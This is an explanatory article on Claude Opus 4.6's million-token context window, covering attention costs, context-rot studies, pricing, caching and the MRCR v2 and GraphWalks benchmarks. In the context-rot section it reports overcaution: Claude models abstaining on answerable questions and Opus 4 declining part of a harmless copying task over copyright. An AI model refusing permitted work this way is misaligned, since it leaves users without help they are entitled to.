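# Claude Opus 4.6 and the 1M-token context window: long-context performance and compaction

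## What is a context window, and why is a long one hard to use?

Claude Opus 4.6 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model in Opus, then Anthropic's most capable line, to accept up to one million tokens of text in a single request, a feature initially offered in beta. Other developers already had million-token models, so the main news was Opus 4.6's score on a test of finding particular passages in inputs of roughly that length. Anthropic reported 76% for Opus 4.6, against 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from the previous autumn. Users had long complained that models become less accurate as a conversation or set of documents grows, and Anthropic called the result "a qualitative shift in how much context a model can actually use".

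### Tokens, prompts and agents

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short common words, pieces of longer ones, and punctuation marks. In English a token is often about three quarters of a word, but each family of models splits text differently, so token counts for different models are only roughly comparable. In *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), inputs containing the same sets of twenty short Wikipedia passages averaged 2,946 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3,465 for LongChat-13B, an open model.

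The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. These include the developer's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, and the answer itself. The prompt is the input that a user or program sends in one request. A model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so a chat program usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and the prompt gets longer every turn.

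One million tokens is over 700,000 words, according to *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis's announcement of Google's first million-token model. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in a note on the announcement, equated that to around seven novels. At the same rate, the 200,000 tokens of earlier Opus models hold about 140,000 words, or a novel and a half. Estimates for code vary. Google equated its million tokens with more than 30,000 lines, while Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) gave a figure of over 75,000, presumably because the two companies use different tokenizers and have different ideas of a typical line.

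People more often need a long context window for agents than for pasting in whole books. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent fixing a bug opens a file, runs the tests, gets an error message, edits the file and runs the tests again, and the software around the model adds every file and error message to the context. A research agent may make tens or hundreds of searches, each of which returns a page of results. The input grows long even though nobody wrote a long prompt, and much of it turns out not to matter.

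### What length costs

Today's large language models mostly use a design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention: the model relates each token to the tokens before it. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. With q for the query, k for a key and d for the length of these lists, the score between token i and an earlier token j is

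s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

and the weight on token j is exp s(i, j) divided by the sum of exp s(i, m) over all tokens m up to and including i. A high score means that token j contributes much to the model's treatment of token i.

The tenth token needs ten scores, the thousandth needs a thousand, and a prompt of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 in total, or about half of n². That is 20 billion scores for 200,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so five times the text requires 25 times as many scores. The model repeats this work in many parallel "heads" in each of its layers. Liu and colleagues give this quadratic growth as the reason developers often trained early transformers with windows of only 512 to 2,048 tokens.

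Total computation rises by less than a factor of 25, because the rest of the network does a fixed amount of work per token. Writing the answer also takes less computation than reading the prompt. Each new token is compared once with the tokens before it, which takes five times as many comparisons at a million tokens as at 200,000.

That single pass is possible only because the computer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows in proportion to the context. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model with published dimensions, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers, so one token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers to the cache. At 2 bytes each, that is 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte.

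At a third of a megabyte per token, a 200,000-token cache would take about 66 gigabytes and a million-token cache about 330, if the model's window were that long. Llama's 70 billion parameters, at the same 2 bytes each, fill about 140 gigabytes, so one user's million-token request would need more than twice as much memory as the model itself.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that shrink the cache by compressing or discarding entries. But physical limits remain. In *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), Google DeepMind researcher Nikolay Savinov said that ten million tokens at once was "close to the thermal limit" of the company's own chips.

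### Why accuracy suffers

The amount of computation required makes long prompts slow and expensive, but it does not by itself make them unreliable. A machine with enough memory can carry out all 500 billion comparisons and still produce a wrong answer. There are other explanations for the unreliability, but no one has fully established any of them for current commercial models.

The most straightforward reason is training. As Anthropic notes, short sequences are more common than long ones in training data, so a model gets less practice at connecting distant pieces of text. For example, MPT-30B, an open model in Liu and colleagues' study, trained first on one trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192, so the longer window got a twentieth as much training. Even a long document doesn't guarantee practice at long range, because in most prose the words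 that help predict the next word are in the same paragraph.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) offers some evidence that training matters a great deal. Its hypothesis was that models overlook material in the middle of an input because their training doesn't emphasise that crucial information can be anywhere. Mistral-7B, an open model, was trained further on synthetic questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some answers depended on one segment of about 128 tokens, others on combining two or more. This training greatly reduced the weakness without any change to the model's architecture. The model was small and the texts were of modest length by present standards, but the result makes it hard to blame the transformer design alone.

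Token position is another difficulty. Attention as described above takes no account of word order, so developers add a position encoding, a numerical signal of where each token stands. A model trained on 2,048 positions has had no training on position 9,000. The usual remedy is to rescale the positions so that they fit the range the model was trained on. LongChat-13B, for instance, extends a window of 2,048 tokens to 16,384 by dividing each position by eight, so that token 8,000 gets roughly the signal that token 1,000 used to have. Neighbouring tokens are then an eighth as far apart as before, and the model has to distinguish smaller differences in position. LongChat's developers trained it further on long sequences to adapt it. Anthropic acknowledges that such methods somewhat reduce the model's understanding of token position.

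Tokens also compete for attention, because the attention weights add up to one and a passage can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose that one relevant token scores higher than N others by a margin m, and that those others all have the same score. Its weight is then eᵐ / (eᵐ + N). For the relevant token to get half the weight, m must be 12.2 with 200,000 other tokens and 13.8 with a million, so adding tokens by itself raises the required margin only slowly.

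Similar passages do far more damage. If the right passage outscores one similar passage by a margin of 1, it gets 73% of the weight the two share. If it outscores seven similar passages by the same margin, it gets only 28% of the weight all eight share. A real model runs many heads over dozens of layers, and some can correct the errors of others, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict error rates. They do suggest that the content of a long prompt may matter as much as its length.

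### Context rot

An advertised context window of a million tokens is the amount of input a model will accept. How much of that input the model can use accurately must be measured separately. Accuracy falls as the input grows, even when the needed information is present, a problem called context rot. Chen and colleagues cite reported losses of 14% to 85% under that condition, a range so wide that it reflects the variety of tasks and models more than any typical case. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual and common to all models, though milder in some.

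The study that made this problem famous tested models that are now outdated. In 2023, Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They mixed that passage with 9, 19 or 29 others that a search system had rated as relevant but that lacked the answer. Then they varied the position of the answering passage from first to last and kept everything else the same. The table shows the share of correct answers with twenty passages, by the position of the answering passage. Each model's context window, in tokens, follows its name.

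| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo (4K) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) | Claude-1.3 (8K) | Claude-1.3 (100K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 75.7% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 57.4% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 63.1% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, using only what it had learned in training. Given twenty passages with the answer in the tenth, it did worse, scoring 53.8%. Given only the right passage, it scored 88.3%. Claude-1.3's accuracy depended much less on the answer's position. It was also nearly perfect at a simpler task, finding one random code among as many as 300, while several other models struggled when the code was in the middle.

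OpenAI and Anthropic each also offered a version of their model with a longer window. On inputs that fitted both versions, the two versions' columns in the table are nearly identical, so the longer window made no difference to accuracy. These inputs averaged under 3,000 tokens, less than 0.3% of what Opus 4.6 accepts.

Later work found a less clear U-shape. *HELMET* (2024) extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens and placed the needle (the piece of text the model has to find) at six depths. Models generally favoured the most recent text. At long lengths, they often found a needle in the middle more easily than one at the start, contrary to the 2023 curve.

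Chroma's technical report *Context Rot* (2025) did much to popularize the term context rot. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications and has a commercial interest in the finding, since retrieval software is meant to keep prompts short, but it released its code and designed the study carefully. Longer tests are usually harder too, so Hong, Troynikov and Huber, who ran the study, tried to hold the difficulty constant and change only the length. They tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, and for the needle searches they used eight input lengths and eleven needle positions, for 194,480 calls in all.

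Accuracy fell as inputs got longer in every experiment. It fell faster when the question and the needle shared little wording or meaning, although the better models handled those same pairs well in short inputs. To test lookalikes, Chroma hid a sentence about the best writing tip from a college classmate and added distractors about a professor's tip or the classmate's worst tip. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Competition for attention would produce this pattern.

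The needle's position made no notable difference in this search. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left the essays intact. Chroma has no explanation for this, and says its experiments do not show what causes any of the decline.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Chroma took 306 questions about long chat histories from an existing benchmark, LongMemEval. It asked each question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better on the short version. Reasoning before answering improved results on both versions but did not close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap because they tended to abstain when given the full history. For example, when asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes,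 Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. GPT models, by contrast, gave confident wrong answers in the needle searches. Many users would care about this difference, but it is lost in a score that counts both as failures.

Every model Chroma tested got worse even at copying text as the text grew longer. The task was to reproduce a run of one repeated word with a single odd one in it ("apple" over and over with one "apples"), at lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. On longer runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro began to insert text that was not in the input. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the attempts, sometimes citing copyright concerns. Position did matter in this task, and models placed the odd word most accurately when it came early. Because the output is as long as the input, the task measures long writing as well as long reading.

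In all these experiments, the model receives one finished prompt. Agents build up their context step by step, a process that Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. They ran four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens) on three benchmarks of hard research questions. They used another model to help classify how the searches ended, and its labels matched human ones 98.7% of the time. Accuracy dropped sharply as the searches grew longer. Early wrong answers were mostly confident, but later, though still long before the window was full, the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they marked as uncertain.

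On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these two ways. Telling the models to keep searching barely lowered the rates, to 57.8% and 53.0%. Some searches are no doubt long because the questions are hard, but Xia and colleagues ran each question five times and found that the models also gave up early in failed runs on questions they usually answered correctly. The models gave up more often as searches grew longer and as a larger share of steps led nowhere, and each effect held when the other factor was kept constant.

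In the most telling comparison, Xia and colleagues kept the same model, Qwen3.5, but had it replace its history with a summary every time it reached 32,000 tokens (a technique called compaction). Inconclusive endings on BrowseComp fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. Some of that gain came from more effort, since the average search used 57.7 tool calls, up from 21.7. Still, 38% of the searches reached no answer. Higher limits of 48,000 and 64,000 tokens gave about the same accuracy with more inconclusive endings.

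Long contexts hurt performance in this study partly by making the work end early, which a needle-in-a-haystack test cannot detect. The study covers only search tasks. It excludes Claude and GPT models because their developers usually encrypt the reasoning text that the analysis needs.

### Million-token windows before Opus 4.6

On 15 February 2024, Google became the first large developer to announce a model with a million-token window. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a standard window of 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in the previous generation, and offered one million in a private preview. Savinov told Gartenberg that the team had planned for 128,000 and that he had proposed the more ambitious goal of a million. Pichai and Hassabis reported that the model found a hidden statement 99% of the time in blocks of up to a million tokens. This was the easiest kind of needle test, in which the model looks for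 one distinctive sentence in unrelated text. Scores like this helped spread the impression that the problem of using long contexts was solved.

Soon afterwards, in its March 2024 announcement of Claude 3, Anthropic said that all three models in the family could accept more than a million tokens (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*). It offered the public 200,000, with the possibility of more for selected customers.

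OpenAI followed on 14 April 2025 with GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all with an input limit of exactly 1,047,576 tokens (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI said the models were better at using long contexts as well as accepting them. However, OpenAI's own charts showed GPT-4.1's accuracy on a test with several near-identical passages falling from 80% to around 50% when the prompt filled the window, the news site The Decoder reported, and in a live demonstration the model took over a minute to find one inserted line in a log file of 450,000 tokens. On 12 August 2025, Anthropic opened a million-token window to developers in beta for Claude Sonnet 4, five times the previous limit.

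By February 2026, windows of this size had existed for two years, and Anthropic had offered one on a cheaper model for six months. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 made better use of such a window, but it has not explained how it achieved this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, lists the sources of the training data and mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, but it does not describe the architecture, the handling of positions or any training on long sequences. The improvement could have come from more and better long examples, as the Mistral experiment suggests, from a different form of attention, or from better use of the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Outsiders cannot tell which of these, or what combination of them, was responsible.

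## What did Anthropic release in February 2026, and what did it cost to use?

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 in the Claude apps, on the major cloud services and on the Claude Platform, its own service for developers, whose programs send requests to the model through an API. The standard context window was still 200,000 tokens. A window of a million tokens was optional, in beta and, according to Anthropic, available only on the Claude Platform. By contrast, the same beta for Sonnet 4 had reached Amazon's cloud on its first day and Google's two weeks later.

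All users could get replies of up to 128,000 tokens from Opus 4.6, twice the previous maximum, according to *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to the release. Output counts towards the 1M-token window, so a full-length reply leaves about 872,000 tokens for everything else.

Anthropic launched compaction on the API the same day, also in beta, which lets a conversation continue after it outgrows the context window. InfoQ (2026), a news site for programmers, called compaction "the more significant architectural update" of the two. That was probably true for many developers, since compaction helps agents with a 200,000-token window as well as those with a million-token one.

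With adaptive thinking, the model could decide when to reason, guided by an effort setting of low, medium, high or max. Previously, developers switched extended thinking on or off and gave it a token budget. At the default setting, high, the model reasoned before almost every answer. The old budgets still worked on Opus 4.6, but Anthropic advised against them. As InfoQ pointed out, customers paid the output price for reasoning, so 30,000 tokens of thinking added 75 cents to a request at the standard rate, even if the visible answer was one line. Anthropic suggested lowering the effort to medium if the model was overthinking a task.

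### Who could use the beta

Opus 4.6 joined the beta for the 1M-token context window, which already covered Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. To turn on the larger window, developers added a beta header, "context-1m-2025-08-07", to each request. The header was named after the month the beta began.

Besides the header, customers needed to be in usage tier 4, Anthropic's highest standard customer level, or to have individually negotiated limits to use the beta as of October 2025 (Anthropic, *Understanding the context window*). Willison (2025), in *12th August 2025*, reported that entering tier 4 required buying $400 in credits, which would exclude casual users but hardly any companies. The October terms predate Opus 4.6 by four months, and Anthropic may have relaxed the tier requirement by February. The header requirement remained until March,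 as did separate rate limits (caps on how much a customer can send in a given time) for long requests.

Subscribers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also use the million-token window during the beta, but had to pay for extra usage on top of their plan.

### The price of a long request

Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as Opus 4.5 and a third of the price of Opus 4.1. For prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, the beta rates were $10 and $37.50.

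The higher rates covered the whole request, and not just the part beyond the 200,000th token. Anthropic stated this rule in its October 2025 price documentation, which dealt with the two Sonnet models then in the beta, and TechInformed, a business technology site, reported the Opus 4.6 price in the same way at launch. With I for the number of input tokens and O for output tokens, the cost in dollars was

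(5 × I + 25 × O) / 1,000,000 if I was at most 200,000, and

(10 × I + 37.5 × O) / 1,000,000 if I was larger.

The price therefore jumped at the threshold. A prompt of exactly 200,000 tokens cost $1.00, and a prompt one token longer cost $2.00. Only input counted toward the threshold, including any text that Anthropic had stored from an earlier request. A developer whose agent was using close to 200,000 input tokens per request had a financial reason to trim its history, regardless of how that affected its work.

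Suppose a lawyer's software sends 900,000 tokens of contracts and gets back a 4,000-token memo. During the beta, the input cost $9.00 and the output cost $0.15, or $9.15 in total. The input would have cost $8.00 if the surcharge had applied only to the tokens past the threshold. After the surcharge ended, the same request cost $4.60, with $4.50 for input and $0.10 for output. Input made up nearly all of the cost in both cases. Even a reply that filled the remaining 100,000 tokens of the window would have cost $3.75 during the beta, less than half as much as the input.

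Google had used the same pricing structure before. Willison lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at $1.25 for input and $10 for output up to 200,000 tokens, and $2.50 and $15 above that. Google also doubled the input price and raised the output price by half, but Gemini was much cheaper than Opus 4.6 at both lengths.

### Repeated requests and prompt caching

Most people who send 900,000 tokens have more than one question to ask about them. Each new question about the same contracts means sending all of them again, and the customer pays the full price each time unless some form of reuse is available.

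Prompt caching avoids most of that expense. Anthropic stores the processed opening of a prompt, and a later request that begins with exactly the same text can reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, writing to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and writing to a one-hour cache costs twice the normal price. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price on Opus 4.6. During the beta, these multipliers applied on top of the long-context rates.

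The table shows what the contracts example costs in each period, for one question and for ten. It assumes that each answer is 4,000 tokens, that every request contains the contracts but not the earlier answers, and that each request arrives before the cache expires. It leaves out the few tokens in the questions.

| Requests about the same 900,000 tokens | During the beta | After the surcharge ended |
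|---|---|---|
| One question | $9.15 | $4.60 |
| Ten questions, no caching | $91.50 | $46.00 |
| Ten questions, five-minute cache | $20.85 | $10.68 |
| Ten questions, one-hour cache | $27.60 | $14.05 |

At standard prices with the five-minute cache, the first question costs $5.73 and each later question costs 55 cents. In this example, caching saves more than removing the surcharge did.

Agents benefit even more because every step resends the history. If an agent sends a 500,000-token request and then 49 more, each 2,000 tokens longer than the last, its context stays below 600,000 tokens, but it sends 27.45 million tokens of input in total. That input costs $137.25 at the standard price, or $14.30 if each request reads all but its newest 2,000 tokens from the cache. The beta rates would double both figures. On 19 February, two weeks after the launch, Anthropic introduced automatic caching,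 which moves the cache point forward as a conversation grows, so developers no longer had to set it themselves.

Caching also shortens the wait, because the model does not have to process the stored text again. When the feature left beta in December 2024, well before Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it cut delays by up to 80%. Fast mode, which Anthropic began testing with Opus 4.6 on 7 February, produced output tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for a higher price. This sped up long answers but did little to shorten the wait while the model processed 900,000 tokens of input. Anthropic removed fast mode from Opus 4.6 on 29 June.

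### The end of the beta

The beta lasted 36 days. On 13 March 2026, Anthropic made the million-token window generally available for Opus 4.6 and for Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model it had released in February. It dropped the surcharge, the header and the separate rate limits. A 900,000-token request now cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. Customers could buy the full window through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, or directly from Anthropic.

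Anthropic also raised the limit on images or PDF pages per request from 100 to 600, though its announcement did not list Amazon's service for this change. Requests to Anthropic's API still could not exceed 32 megabytes, which allowed an average of about 53 kilobytes per image if all 600 were sent in the request itself. The company raised the size limit to 128 megabytes in late October.

With Opus 4.6, a million-token context window became the default for Claude Code subscribers on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, at no extra charge. This probably affected more people's daily work than the API price did. Subscribers now had five times as much room before Claude Code needed to compact a session, and they didn't need to know about beta headers to get it.

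The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows* described the old premium as up to 100%, which is right for input, but the premium for output was 50%. Anthropic gave no reason for dropping it. Long prompts still needed extra attention computation. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to serve them, or it may have decided to absorb the cost to simplify pricing. It still prices by length for Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model it released in October 2026, which costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

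The two older Sonnet models did not get the new terms. Anthropic ended their million-token beta on 30 April 2026, after which requests to them over 200,000 tokens returned an error. It retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so outsiders can no longer use Anthropic's API to repeat the comparison with that model that made Opus 4.6's context window famous.

### Access in late 2026

Opus 4.6 is still on sale at $5 and $25. Anthropic labels it a legacy model, meaning it will get no more updates and may later be withdrawn, and recommends a newer Opus. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 5 February 2027, a year after release, as the earliest retirement date. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and as of 3 December 2026 it had given none for Opus 4.6. Google Cloud lists the same date. Other companies can drop the model sooner. GitHub (2026), for example,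 scheduled its removal from the coding assistant Copilot for 1 September.

How much of the window a subscriber gets depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Opus 4.6 has a 500,000-token window in the chat app and a 200,000-token window in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Claude Code still offers the full million, but users must now select the million-token version by name, and those on the cheaper Pro plan must also enable usage credits.

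All of Anthropic's current models have a million-token context window on the API: Fable 5.2, its restricted counterpart Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than Opus 4.6.

However, the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April 2026 splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, with the exact increase depending on the content. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also use it, and Anthropic gave a similar figure for Sonnet 5. A million of the new tokens hold about as much text as 770,000 of the old ones. If Opus 4.6's window holds 750,000 English words, as InfoQ estimated, a newer model's million-token window holds about 580,000.

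On Opus 4.7, the 900,000 tokens of contracts in the earlier example would become about 1.17 million and no longer fit in the context window. A text that is 700,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 would still fit, at about 910,000, but reading it would cost $4.55 instead of $3.50, although the two models have the same price per token. Opus 5.5 has a lower price per token, but assuming it uses the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, reading the text would cost $3.64, still slightly more than on Opus 4.6.

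## What do the MRCR v2 and GraphWalks tests measure?

Anthropic announced scores of 76% for Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5 on MRCR v2, a public test from OpenAI. MRCR stands for Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution, which means working out what a phrase such as "the fourth poem" refers to in a conversation with many turns. Anthropic also ran GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, in which the model follows links through a long list. Both tests are artificial, and a program can generate problems of almost any length and mark the answers.

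### The needle test and its limits

Before these tests, the usual long-context test was needle in a haystack, in which a model searches a long text for one out-of-place sentence. Greg Kamradt published the best-known version in 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did very well on the test in 2024.

Jain and Velingker (2026) point out in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* that the answer is in one small part of the text, and a model that finds it needs nothing else. The needle also tends to differ from the surrounding text, so little else competes with it for attention, even in a very long text.

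By April 2025 the test no longer separated good models from mediocre ones. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions found the needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Brazilian language model, dropped the test because most current models scored above 98%, and used MRCR instead.

### How an MRCR problem works

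Google introduced MRCR in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. Kiran Vodrahalli and colleagues developed it further later that year in *Michelangelo*, a paper on tests whose answers depend on a structure running through the text rather than on a single passage. In MRCR, that structure is the order in which a user made certain requests.

Several versions of MRCR exist, so two scores labelled "MRCR" may come from different tests. Google reported Gemini 2.0's scores on an internal version that outside researchers could not use, which Mai and Attia (2025) complained about in *HELM Long Context*. OpenAI published its own version alongside GPT-4.1, and Anthropic used that one.

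An OpenAI problem is a long invented conversation. The user asks for a series of short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs and a blog post about rocks, and the assistant writes each one. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical. In the last message, the user tells the model to reproduce the reply to one of these identical requests, word for word, with a random string in front of it. In a sample problem that Mai and Attia print, the model must write "dejbsyVpvK" followed by the sixth riddle about cars, and nothing else.

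*Oolong* (2025), a paper introducing another long-context benchmark, points out that the needles and the surrounding text come from the same source, unlike in the ordinary needle test. The conversation about tapir poems may also contain a short story about tapirs and a poem about frogs, but the other tapir poems are the hardest to tell from the right one. The eight requests have the same wording, so a model that went by wording alone would give each an eighth of its attention. The model has to keep track of their order, then copy out a whole reply without drifting into a similar one.

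The number of needles makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model scored close to 100% with four needles in prompts of up to 256K tokens, but 77.0% with eight needles in prompts of 128K to 256K. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, scored 29.6% with eight needles at that length and only 65.3% in prompts of 4K to 8K tokens, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 words, so much of the difficulty for that model was already present in short prompts. Anthropic reports only the eight-needle version.

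The "v2" refers to a correction made on 5 December 2025. The answer key had been wrong for about 5% of the tasks, so a model that answered those tasks correctly would have lost marks. Scores from before the fix are not strictly comparable with later ones.

### How partial credit works

Suppose a short conversation contains five requests: a poem about rain, a story about rain, another poem about rain, a poem about snow and a third poem about rain. The three rain poems have one line each:

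- "Rain taps the roof all night"
- "Rain taps the glass all day"
- "Soft rain, come home to me"

In the last message, the user asks for the second poem about rain, with "Q7x" added to the front. The right answer is "Q7xRain taps the glass all day". A model that counted everything about rain, not just the poems, would return the story.

A reply without the required opening string scores zero. Otherwise the marking program compares the reply with the right answer using SequenceMatcher, a standard tool in the programming language Python. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, repeats the search on either side of that run, and adds up the matches. With M for the number of matching characters and T for the number of characters in both texts together, the score is

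2M / T

Scores range from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. For example, "abcd" and "bcde" share the run "bcd", so they score 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75. Developers usually report the mean match ratio, which is the average of these scores over all problems, as a percentage.

The table applies the rule to five possible replies in the rain example. The character counts leave out the opening string.

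| Reply | Matching characters | Total characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second poem, exact | 27 | 54 | 1.00 |
| Second poem, but ending in "night" | 24 | 56 | 0.86 |
| First poem | 19 | 55 | 0.69 |
| Third poem | 8 | 53 | 0.30 |
| Second poem, exact, without "Q7x" | not counted | not counted | 0 |

The first poem is the wrong answer, but it scores 0.69 because the two poems share most of their words. The last reply scores 0 even though it contains the right poem and would satisfy many users, so MRCR also tests whether a model follows a formatting instruction.

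With partial credit, a score of 76% does not necessarily mean that the model got 76% of the problems right. In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) scored the same answers both by similarity and by exact match. They tested three models on 200 eight-needle problems, five times each. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two scores, is the average credit for replies that were not exact.

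| Model and bin | Exactly right | Match ratio | Average credit when not exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, 256K | 53.8% | 78.5% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, 512K | 45.4% | 63.6% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, 256K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, 512K | 36.2% | 43.7% | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.2, 256K | 40.2% | 48.2% | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2, 512K | 42.6% | 52.0% | 0.16 |

In the 256K bin, DeepSeek's model is less than five points behind Qwen's by match ratio, but 26 points behind by exact answers. Under exact marking, a single missing comma makes an otherwise correct reply count as a failure. The averages don't show whether DeepSeek's high partial credit came from finding the right text and copying it with small slips, or from picking the wrong text when the candidates were similar.

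If w is the average credit for an inexact reply, a match ratio of 0.76 corresponds to an exact share of (0.76 − w) / (1 − w). The values of w in the table would put that share between 48% and 73%. Anthropic published only the match ratio for Opus 4.6, so the model's exact share is unknown. Some outside researchers, including Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *ATLAS*, give credit only for exact replies to the same problems, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

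### Length bins and the number of problems

OpenAI sorts the problems into bins by length, counting 1,024 tokens as 1K. The 256K bin holds prompts of 131,073 to 262,144 tokens. Anthropic gives the limits of the 1M bin as 524K and 1,024K, presumably 524,288 and 1,048,576 tokens, so a "1M" score includes some prompts only a little over half that long.

The upper limit of the 1M bin is also higher than the million tokens that Anthropic's API accepts, and Claude's tokenizer counts the same text differently from OpenAI's, so some problems do not fit in the public context window. Anthropic ran the full set internally with a larger window and separately scored the problems that fit.

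Huang and colleagues used 792 eight-needle problems across eight length bins, or about 99 per bin, so one problem is worth about one percentage point. If the problems were independent, a score of 76% on 99 of them would have a standard error of up to about four points. Huang and colleagues note that several problems share the same underlying conversation, which makes the uncertainty larger. Anthropic averaged five runs for Opus 4.6, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but adds no new problems. Chance cannot explain the gap between 76% and 18.5%, but it could easily explain a gap of two or three points between models.

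### How GraphWalks works

Most of a GraphWalks prompt is a list of edges, which are arrows from one node to another. The nodes have random hexadecimal names (digits and the letters a to f), so the model cannot guess an answer from general knowledge. A question of one of two types follows the list. In a breadth-first search (BFS), the model must name all nodes at a given number of steps from a starting node. In a parents problem, it must name all nodes with an arrow pointing to a given node.

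Here is a list of six edges, with shortened names:

3f → a1, 7c → 52, a1 → d0, 9e → d0, 3f → 7c, 7c → d0

One step from 3f leads to a1 and 7c, and two steps lead to 52 and d0, so the answer to a BFS of depth 2 is 52 and d0. The parents of d0 are a1, 9e and 7c.

OpenAI says that a model, or even a person, could in theory solve an MRCR problem in one read-through, whereas GraphWalks requires moving back and forth. In the example, the edge from 7c to 52 comes before the edge from 3f to 7c, so someone tracing a path from 3f has no reason to note the earlier edge until they learn that 7c is on the path, and then they have to go back for it.

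A parents problem needs only one pass through the edge list if the reader already knows which node to look for, but GraphWalks puts the question after the edges. Zou and Tang tested the effect of this order by adding a copy of the question before the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's share of exact answers rose from 29.2% to 53.0% on parents problems, but only from 31.6% to 33.4% on BFS problems. The smaller gain makes sense because a BFS also depends on nodes the model discovers only during the search.

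Zou and Tang explain the effect of order with a simplified reader that has limited memory and goes through the text once. In their example, the text describes a series of changes to something that can be in any of m states. If the reader knows the starting state from the beginning, it needs to remember only the current state, which takes log₂ m bits. If it learns the starting state at the end, it may need to remember where every possible starting state leads, which takes up to m log₂ m bits. With 1,024 states, the first case takes 10 bits and the second takes up to 10,240. This is a worst-case argument, not a model of how a transformer reads GraphWalks, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens through its KV cache.

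They then gave the DeepSeek model its own reasoning from five earlier attempts. The model got 43.0% of parents problems and 41.8% of BFS problems exactly right when the reasoning came after the list, and 81.8% and 58.8% when it came before. A low GraphWalks score can therefore reflect the layout of the prompt as well as its length.

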